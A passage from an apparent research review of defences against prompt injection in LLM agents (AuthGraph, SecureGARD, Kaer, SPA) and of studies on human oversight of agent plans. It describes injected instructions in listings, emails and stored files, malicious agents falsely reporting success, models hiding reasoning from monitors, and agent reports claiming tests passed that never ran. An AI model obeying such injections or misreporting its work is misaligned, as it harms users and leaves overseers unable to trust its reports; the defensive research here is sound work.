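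The model that writes the plan may restrict an argument only if the request determines its value. If the user had asked for an email to "Alice" without giving an address, the model would have to leave `to` unrestricted, and an attacker's address would pass the check. In the generated plans, 61% of goals left their arguments unrestricted. In about 15% of the harmless runs, the plan also left out a tool that the agent used.

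The replays assume that an agent gives up after a blocked call, although a real one might find another way to cause the harm or finish the task. In a live pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without the audit, so the pilot could not show whether the audit prevents attacks. A simpler defence built into AgentDojo, in which a model selects the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed in complete runs and did not reduce the number of tasks completed. On this benchmark, the case for using a graph instead of a plain list of tools is fairly weak.

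### AuthGraph: comparing the run with the task

An intent graph can tie a tool call's argument to a value in the user's request. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) introduces AuthGraph, which can also specify which tool a value must come from. AuthGraph compares a graph of what the agent did with a graph of what the task warrants.

A model called the Graph Builder builds the first graph from the full record of the run, including untrusted text. The graph contains the user's input, the tool outputs, the agent's decisions and intermediate results. Its links show which result came from which input and which decisions led to a tool call. Injected text can cause the Graph Builder to record the wrong source for a value, so the later checks don't rely on the sources it records.

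A separate planner model writes the second graph, the *authorization graph*, from the user's request and the tool catalog. The graph lists the expected calls in order. For each security-critical argument, it specifies whether the value must come from the user's request, the output of named tools, or reasoning over that output. The planner can also leave the source open.

Suppose the user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. One hotel listing contains an injected instruction to book flight EVIL-123 and visit a web page. The planner sees only the request and the catalog, so the injected text cannot affect the authorization graph. If the planner had also read the listing, it might have added the web page to the plan and accepted the hotel search as a source of flight codes. The two graphs would then agree, so comparing them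 would not reveal the attack. Limiting the planner's input in this way assumes that the catalog is trustworthy, because a poisoned tool description would still reach the planner.

AuthGraph compares the graphs in three layers:

1. Once the agent has gone through all the planned steps, code blocks any further call to a tool that the authorization graph does not include.
2. If a call departs from the plan earlier, a model judges whether it is a harmless extra step, a sign that the agent skipped a step, or suspicious. Calls to tools listed elsewhere in the plan go straight to the third layer.
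3. The checker looks for each argument's value in its permitted source. For a value that the agent should have copied from a tool, code searches the tool's original output first and asks a model if it finds no match.

In the flight example, the second layer rejects the visit to the web page. The third layer finds only flights FL-456 and FL-789 in the flight search results, so it should reject EVIL-123.

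However, under the published prompt, the third-layer model must accept a value unless it can quote an injected instruction from the permitted source. The instruction to book EVIL-123 is in the hotel listing, which is not a permitted source, so a model that followed the prompt literally would accept the flight. Wang and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. The model also reads raw tool outputs, so injected text could influence it.

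The results were nevertheless strong, particularly on the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% | 54% → 58% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% | 43% → 44% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% | 55% → 47% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% | 38% → 31% |

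With GPT-4o, 21% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without the second layer, 18% without the third and 12% without the first. AuthGraph therefore depends heavily on a model's judgement of unexpected calls. The tests did not remove the first graph, so they don't show what it adds. The checker takes only the calls and their arguments from that graph, and an ordinary harness log would already contain those.

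The AgentDyn scores leave out two successful attacks in which the user had told the agent to rely on a source that the attacker had changed. In one example of this kind, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a file. An attacker has added an instruction to the file to invite a different address. If the agent obeys, it still uses the expected tools and source, so AuthGraph cannot distinguish this run from a legitimate one. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file and the agent did not exceed its authority. This is a reasonable definition of authorization, but the attack still gives a stranger access to the repository.

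If a task's later steps depend on what the agent finds, the planner can mark a step for replanning and list the tools that the new steps may use. When the agent reaches that step, the planner reads the tool output and extends the graph, and code rejects any tool not on the list. Because the planner reads tool output, untrusted text can reach it. That text cannot add a tool, but it might influence which sources the planner accepts for an argument.

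### SecureGARD: what each kind of action requires

SecureGARD checks whether the facts that an action depends on hold at the moment of the call. Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, map each tool to a general class of action, so that two email tools with different names share the same rules. An ontology then links each class of action to states of the world through four relations. The examples show how they could apply to the report task:

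| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | The state must hold before the action | Sending requires a reviewed summary |
| `establishes` | A successful action makes the state true | A completed review makes the summary reviewed |
| `invalidates` | A successful action ends the state | Editing the summary means that it is no longer reviewed |
| `observes` | The action can reveal whether the state holds | A directory lookup can verify Alice's address |

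These rules stay fixed while the agent works. The harness separately keeps the facts it has verified during the current task. Let Aₜ be those facts before action x, and let o be the tool's output after some filtering. If x succeeds, the facts become

Aₜ₊₁ = (Aₜ \ Inv(x)) ∪ Est(x) ∪ Obs(x, o),

where the three functions give the states that x invalidates, establishes and observes. An edit after the review would therefore remove "reviewed" from the facts, and sending would have to wait for another review. Claims by the agent or in the text of an email do not count as verified facts.

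Before each call, SecureGARD works out which required states are missing:

M = Req(x) \ Aₜ.

The call is *forbidden* if it goes beyond what the user's request and the tool permissions allow. Otherwise, it is *ready* if M is empty and *waiting* if not.

Xiong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. An injected email supplies an attacker's address and claims that it is already verified. Sending requires a verified recipient, which leads to three decisions:

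1. The agent proposes sending the file to the address in the email. Req(x) contains "this address is verified as Dora's", but Aₜ does not, so M = {verified recipient}. The call is waiting.
2. The `observes` relation identifies a contact lookup as a way to find out. The lookup has no missing requirements, so M = ∅ and the call is ready. It returns Dora's real address.
3. SecureGARD checks the original call again. The address now conflicts with the verified one, so the call is forbidden.

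A new call with Dora's real address would be ready.

The rules come from a small initial ontology and from training runs on AgentDojo. A model proposes new rules from verified results, and each proposal needs evidence from more than one task. Software then checks that the rules remain consistent, still lead to certain protected conclusions, and fit a separate set of validation tasks. Xiong and colleagues accepted 24 new rules and froze the ontology. On tasks from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which was not used in training, the new rules reduced attack success from 4.3% to 0%.

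With the frozen ontology, no attack succeeded on any of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% | 37.3% → 61.6% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% | 69.9% → 69.8% |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% | 37.7% → 32.5% |
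| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5% → 0% | 23.7% → 35.3% | 14.8% → 22.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% | 35.7% → 22.5% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% | 69.6% → 21.2% |

The last row is the least favourable because few attacks had succeeded against Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn to begin with, and stopping them reduced the number of tasks it completed by almost two thirds. The relations also can't yet express conditions that involve time, such as an approval that expires after a day.

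### Why zero successful attacks is not a guarantee

The ontology checks were only partly responsible for SecureGARD's result of zero successful attacks. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini. In 421 of them (88.3%), a filter changed at least one tool output before the agent saw it. In 38 runs, the agent proposed an action that served the attack. In 26 of those, the checks let at least one such action through and it was carried out, though none of the 26 runs achieved the attacker's whole goal.

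A true success rate slightly above zero could also produce no successes in 477 attacks. If each of n independent attacks succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 477 attacks. A rate of up to 0.6% is therefore compatible with the result, so an agent facing a thousand similar attacks could still fall for about six. Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds and again saw no success in 1,908 runs, but each seed used the same 477 attacks. They also say that the result does not guarantee security.

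The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but a real attacker can keep changing the text until something works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures the effect of such changes on seven browsing agents, none of them running SecureGARD. The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts per task, the success rates rose to 31–95%, with GPT-5.5's rising from 0.5% to 65%.

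Checks in ordinary code may be harder to defeat this way, because the attacker also has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using Progent and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one such attack, written by hand. They also point out that most of twelve earlier defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but once attackers adapted to them, most failed more than 90% of the time.

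### Kaer: a fixed vocabulary for changing the plan

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) considers a team of agents in which one may be malicious. A trusted program, the *orchestrator*, assigns the subtasks of a plan to the agents one at a time. In many such systems, an agent that fails explains the problem in its own words, and a planning model uses the explanation to revise the plan. A malicious agent can inject instructions through this explanation.

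In Kaer, an agent that fails can report only reasons from a fixed list of 13, such as "access denied" or "input lacks required datum". The agent itself can report 12 of these, and the other is for an agent that never replies. Because an agent may give several reasons at once, it can send at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different reports, while free text would allow a practically unlimited number.

The planner can then change the unfinished part of the plan with seven operations:

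| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again |
| Revise directive | Gives a subtask new instructions |
| Rescope | Changes the capabilities that a subtask may use |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent |
| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
| Rewire | Adds or removes a link that passes one subtask's output to another |

Since a series of such operations could still build almost any plan, the orchestrator also checks the result. Let Cⱼ be the capabilities given to subtask j, C(Aⱼ) those that its agent offers, and C_T those that the user has allowed for the task. A valid plan must satisfy

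Cⱼ ⊆ C(Aⱼ) and Cⱼ ⊆ C_T

for every subtask. In addition, each agent's output may go only to agents that its policy permits, and a later subtask must use the output of every subtask except the last.

Suppose one agent has read the sales records and a second is writing the summary. The second agent finds that it needs an exchange rate and reports "input lacks required datum". The planner adds a subtask in which a web agent looks up the rate, and changes the plan so that the second agent receives the result. Without that second change, the plan would fail the check because nothing would use the subtask's output. If the user has not allowed web access for this task, the orchestrator has to ask before it accepts the plan.

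The planner must infer that an exchange rate is missing, because the writer cannot name it. Kaer often fails at this step. If an agent discovers that the figures are on a particular web page, it can't tell the planner which page.

To test Kaer, Mallick and colleagues created Cintra, a benchmark of 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work, and 14 goals for a malicious agent. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no such protection, and with ControlValve, which decides before the task starts which agents may follow one another and what instructions they may receive. Each system faced 820 attacks and 70 harmless runs per model:

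| System | Successful attacks: GPT-5.6 Sol / GPT-5.6 Terra / DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tasks completed: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65.0% / 52.2% / 49.9% | 91.4% / 78.6% / 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 30.2% / 19.6% / 21.3% | 54.3% / 34.3% / 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 24.3% / 23.7% / 27.7% | 74.3% / 60.0% / 51.4% |
| Kaer | 7.7% / 12.0% / 20.1% | 64.3% / 65.7% / 41.4% |

The comparison with free-text reports is the most informative, because only the failure reports differ. The fixed reasons reduced successful attacks with all three models, though by much less with DeepSeek.

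Many of the remaining attacks did not involve a failure report. A malicious agent could skip its work and report "Done", and this attack succeeded in 34% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol. Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so it did not detect this. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply, caught all of these cases with the same model. An agent could also hide instructions in apparently successful output, which Kaer passed to the next agent. An agent could also falsely report that it lacked a capability, so that the planner would give the work to the agent the attacker wanted.

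Mallick and colleagues then added a model that examines each successful output and either accepts it or returns one of the fixed reasons. When the malicious agent always claimed success, this check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 models. It also raised the number of tasks completed with DeepSeek from 29 to 38 of 70, because DeepSeek agents often reported success after honest mistakes.

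### SPA: plans that span several requests

Even if an agent's planner is protected during one request, an attack can still reach a later planner through what the agent stored. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an injected instruction. The instruction could alter Tuesday's plan, and even with a correct plan, the agent could send the money to the attacker's account.

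SPA writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and does not revise it. Each stored result keeps its information-flow labels. On Tuesday, the planner receives only a description of the invoice, such as its format and the purpose of the step that fetched it. It can write a step that retrieves the invoice, but never receives the contents. Before running the plan, SPA checks the labels and rejects the plan if it would send an untrusted account number to a payment tool that requires trusted input.

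With GPT-5.4-nano, 0.4% of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded when SPA used fixed plans without labels, and none succeeded with labels. The labels reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, because many legitimate tasks use outside data in an important action. On a version of AgentDojo that splits each task into several requests, the labels reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%.

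These attacks were a weak test of stored instructions, because only 0.6% of them succeeded even when later planners could read everything in storage. Girrens and Wang therefore recommend tests designed for delayed attacks, which might show more benefit from hiding the stored contents from later planners.

### Who writes the plan and how it copes with new tasks

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents in changing environments have to revise both their plans and their policies, and that doing so securely is a central challenge. The four main designs give new information very different routes into the plan:

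| Design | Who writes it | When it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent graph audit | A model, from the request and tool catalog | Never during the task, though the guardian can excuse a call |
| AuthGraph | One model plans and another records the run | At steps marked in advance, using only listed tools |
| SecureGARD | Developers and a model that proposes rules before deployment | Rules stay fixed; facts change after verified results |
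| Kaer | A model, subject to the orchestrator's checks | After a reported failure, through seven operations |

AgentDojo does little to test how these designs cope with unfamiliar tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan in response to what it discovers. Every task in their own benchmark requires this.

AuthGraph and SecureGARD were both tested on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini. Without an attack, AuthGraph completed 37% of tasks, compared with 50% for the undefended agent. SecureGARD completed 20%, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent in its own paper. The two papers report similar figures for several rival defences, so their set-ups were probably close. AuthGraph probably completed more tasks because it can extend its plan, although its more lenient treatment of unexpected calls may also have helped. AuthGraph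 allowed 2% of attacks, while SecureGARD allowed none.

Shavit did not test the intent graph audit on AgentDyn. The simple tool filter that did very well on AgentDojo also chooses its tools from the request alone, and it completed only 3–7% of AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini. A fixed intent graph would probably have similar trouble, since the guardian would have to approve many necessary calls outside the graph without seeing the tool outputs that made them necessary.

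Kaer was tested on a different benchmark and against a different kind of attacker than AuthGraph, so we can't tell from its results whether its repairs work better than AuthGraph's replanning. On Cintra, Kaer solved the same 8 of 14 tasks with both GPT-5.6 models and rarely completed the other 6. Most of those 6 needed a fact that an agent had discovered but could not pass to the planner. AuthGraph's planner could have read such a fact directly, but it could also have read any instruction an attacker had placed beside it.

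## Whether structured plans help people oversee agents

AuthGraph and SecureGARD stopped nearly all the attacks in their tests, partly by having a program compare each tool call with an explicit plan. These results don't show that a plan helps a person understand what an agent is doing and correct the agent. Unlike a program, which applies the same test to every step, a person may skim the plan, misread it or trust it because it looks sensible.

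The first claim can also depend on the second, because a person often has to choose the rules the program enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules in advance with people who approved actions as they came up. In an initial sample of 94, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, but the full sample gave a similar result.

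Studies of human oversight also measure different things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). In the report task, a user might think they checked carefully, open two of the sales records and still miss the wrong figure.

### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

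Some users already plan with their agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching the run and reviewing the result.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on plan editing, in which 248 people recruited online used a GPT-3.5 agent for six simulated everyday tasks. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. An answer counted as right if the person trusted a plan that the researchers had rated as perfect, or distrusted one they had rated lower.

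| Task | Original plan | Judged the plan rightly (range over the four groups) | Correct outcome: no involvement → both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% → 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% → 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% → 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 80–97% | 95% → 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 82–90% | 98% → 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85% | 6% → 22% |

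On average, each group judged about half the plans correctly. Since half of the original plans were sound, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have done just as well. Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, mainly because people made sound plans worse. Those who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

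The low scores on flawed plans somewhat exaggerate the problem. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency trades are a clearer case of misplaced trust. The plan put two trades into one step, the agent carried out only one of them, and at least 73% of people in every group trusted the plan. Editing helped a few people fix the plan.

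For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people check each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but letting them edit only the plan did not help. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the general problem the "goal-plan-execution gap", because errors can arise both when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it carries the plan out.

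GPT-3.5 is an old model, and better agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but their wrong plans might also look more convincing. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explanations helped people judge whether a plan was correct. Having the model refine its plan showed some potential to increase trust but did not significantly improve people's judgement.

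Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They tested four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people using live websites. Problematic actions were less common with the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. A plan may therefore help more by preventing problematic actions than by helping the user notice them.

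### Reviewing what the agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the standard interface, which lists the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

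The second study tried three summaries of a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the assumptions the agent had made and what had to be true for the answer to be correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 s |
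| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 s |

The flowchart, which looks most like a graph of the run, did worst. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable, even though the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of them. The comparison is only suggestive, because each summary came with its own tasks and some of those tasks may have been harder than others. People using the specification also went back to the full record more often, which may have helped them.

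The third study balanced the tasks and compared the standard record with a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the standard record. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance with 12 people. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the standard record.

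Other tools make a run easier to read, but there is less evidence on whether people catch more errors with them. In a test of how well people could find and understand information in agents' runs, eight people took 90 seconds on average to answer questions with *AgentGUI* (2026), compared with 145 seconds with an existing interface. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier point. One user started a branch to remind the agent to settle the details of a design before building it. Another found from the diagram that parts of a job had failed because the agent lacked permission to write files. These examples show how structure can help people correct an agent, but they don't show how often it does.

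People also have limited attention for such displays. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as the screen changed. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much effort to read.

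There is even less direct evidence on the graphs that matter for permissions. None of these studies asked people to use a graph of grants, approvals and sources to find a stale approval or an address that came from an untrusted note.

### Plans in ordinary language and in PDDL

Researchers have compared plan formats without human reviewers. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal language in which each action has preconditions and effects. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had models plan 104 web tasks in ordinary language and in PDDL. The researchers compared the plans with reference plans based on experts' annotations. An agent then tried to carry out each plan and could replan once after a failure.

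The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano before and after replanning. The percentages have different denominators, so one can rise without another falling.

| Measure | Percentage of | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that match nothing in the reference | The model's steps | 29.4% → 35.0% | 15.4% → 15.4% |
| Reference steps missing from the plan | The reference steps | 4.2% → 4.0% | 2.2% → 14.5% |
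| Reference steps with an exact match | The reference steps | 60.6% → 56.1% | 67.7% → 59.0% |

PDDL plans contained fewer extra steps, which would make them quicker to review, but after replanning they seemed to omit many more steps than before. Part of that increase may come from the method. If the model decided to continue its old plan, it was told to list only the remaining steps, so a comparison with the full reference could count completed steps as missing. This explanation is uncertain because the plans in ordinary language showed no such increase.

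With the other two models, PDDL again led to fewer extra steps in the first plan but hardly changed the share of missing steps. A model assigned all these labels. Aghzal and colleagues checked samples of its other judgements by hand and agreed with 82–86% of them, but did not report a similar check of the step matching.

A formal plan can also contain the same mistake as an informal one. One task required Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. Both the plan in ordinary language and the PDDL version, `(filter_by_year "before 2015")`, left out the lower limit. A reviewer might spot this sooner in the shorter PDDL version, but nobody tested that.

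The preconditions offer less protection than they appear to, because the model wrote them after the plan and was instructed to make sure the plan satisfied them. A program that checked the plan against them would mostly be testing whether the model had followed that instruction. For the check to be independent, the preconditions would need to come from somewhere else, as they do in SecureGARD's ontology.

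Replanning made the plans less like the reference but increased the number of tasks completed, because the agent had learned how the website worked. A plan that differs from the reference is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Whether leaving the plan signals a problem

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined this question in 5,851 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They sorted planned and actual steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. If P is the sequence of planned steps and L is the log of actual ones, the divergence is

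Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but it runs the tests before editing. The longest shared series has two steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The average divergence was 0.36 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Actions outside the plan were normal, since a typical plan had 6 steps and a typical log had 59.

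This measure would miss some serious departures, such as an agent editing the wrong file, because the edit still matches a planned "write" step. Developers may also change code for reasons unrelated to its quality, or leave bad code in place. Even so, the result is good evidence against treating every departure as a warning. For permissions, a departure matters only if the new step is outside the grant.

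Some specific omissions are more informative. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor for coding agents that uses fixed rules to detect ten patterns. LivePlan blocks an agent that tries to edit code before locating the bug or to submit a fix without testing it. If an agent searches the code for a long time, LivePlan only gives advice, because a difficult bug may require a long search.

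LivePlan raised the success rates of three models by 5 to 15 percentage points on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The gain was 2 to 6 points when its rules triggered only standard messages, and the rest came from adding a stronger model to give specific advice. The rules also detect repeated actions and stalled work, so these gains do not measure the effect of plan compliance alone.

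Making an agent follow a plan can make it perform worse if the plan is wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested SAGE, which has a stronger model study a finished run and write a new plan for a second attempt. SAGE lowered the success rate with two of the three models. In one case, the agent had solved the problem on its first attempt, but the new plan directed it to a file that did not exist. On the second attempt, it spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a fix.

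### How well models compare plans with actions

Since fixed rules cannot interpret every step, some developers use a model to judge whether an agent followed its plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Goal-Plan-Action evaluation with a separate model judge for each kind of failure. For example, one judge assesses the quality of the plan and another assesses whether the actions followed it. An agent can follow a bad plan perfectly, and a single score would hide this.

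They tested the judges on 59 runs of a research agent in which people had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges found 95% of these errors, compared with about 55% for a single judge with a general prompt. The judge for plan adherence found 89% of the 65 plan-adherence errors, but only 52% of its findings matched a marked error. The true share of correct findings is probably higher, because the annotators missed some errors.

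The same judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, so it is much better at ranking runs by how closely they followed the plan than at flagging individual steps. It could help an investigator decide which runs to read first, but a harness that blocked every step it flagged would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Judging the plans themselves was harder. The judge used for that task found 71% of the marked errors, and 37% of its findings matched a marked error, though there were only 14 such errors.

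Jia and colleagues could not use the plan judges on two other agents, a coding agent and Snowflake's own data agent, because those agents' records contained no explicit plan.

### When the stated plan is not the real cause

A model's written plan may not describe what determines its actions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A reviewer could therefore approve a sensible plan that leaves out the reason for an important step.

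An agent's final report does not solve this problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned about 9% of the actions in the log. To see whether a report R was closer to the plan or to the log, they calculated

[LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|.

A positive value means the report resembles the plan more. The value tended to rise with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and the relationship remained after controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Someone who compares only the plan and the report may therefore find them consistent even though the agent did something else. According to the report from one session, all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run.

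A plan can limit an agent's actions without explaining them. If the intent graph audit allows email only to Alice, it rejects an email to Bob whatever the agent's reason for writing it. But neither the audit nor the harness's log can show why the agent chose one permitted action over another, such as why it included some figures in the summary and left out others.

### Mistakes in turning text into a graph

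If the plan starts as ordinary text, a model usually has to convert it into steps and links. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found that 33 were not in the agent's text. The model also missed an intention in 9 of 50 passages. An invented step is dangerous in a permission check because it can make an unplanned call look planned.

Linking claims to evidence was harder. A model marked 67% of 99 claims from agents' reports as supported by the log, while a person who checked the same claims accepted only 36%. A graph built from the model's answers would have linked many unsupported claims to evidence.

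Developers can avoid some of these errors by having the agent write its plan in a structured form from the start. However, in 535 sessions with both a task list and a prose plan, the two agreed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.275. Agents tended to write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose later, in terms of the code. Both may be accurate, so the graph has to store them separately. The harness can also mark any link that a model inferred and keep the original text beside it.

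### Trusting a tidy graph too much

A clear diagram can make a run look more reliable than it was. In the third Magentic-UI study, the researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so the interface showed a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to participants' higher confidence in wrong answers. A graph of approvals could have the same effect if a model supplied a false link.

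This is an argument for changing what people see, though a program can still use the full graph. In the report task, the user could see only a warning that the email contains an unapproved version, with the differences from the approved one. This fits what Chen, Zhang and colleagues found, that people's interventions depended partly on whether they could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgement.

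Showing only the problems is also risky, because a user may take a lack of warnings as proof that nothing is wrong. The display could reduce this risk by listing what the program could not check, such as whether Alice still works for the partner. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions, but other users may find a short list reassuring.

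Researchers could test this directly by adapting the design of *Looks Fine to Me*, in which each participant completes programming tasks with no defect, an obvious defect or a silent one. For an approval graph, the silent defect could be an outdated approval or a false link. The test would measure whether people catch the defect and how confident they feel.
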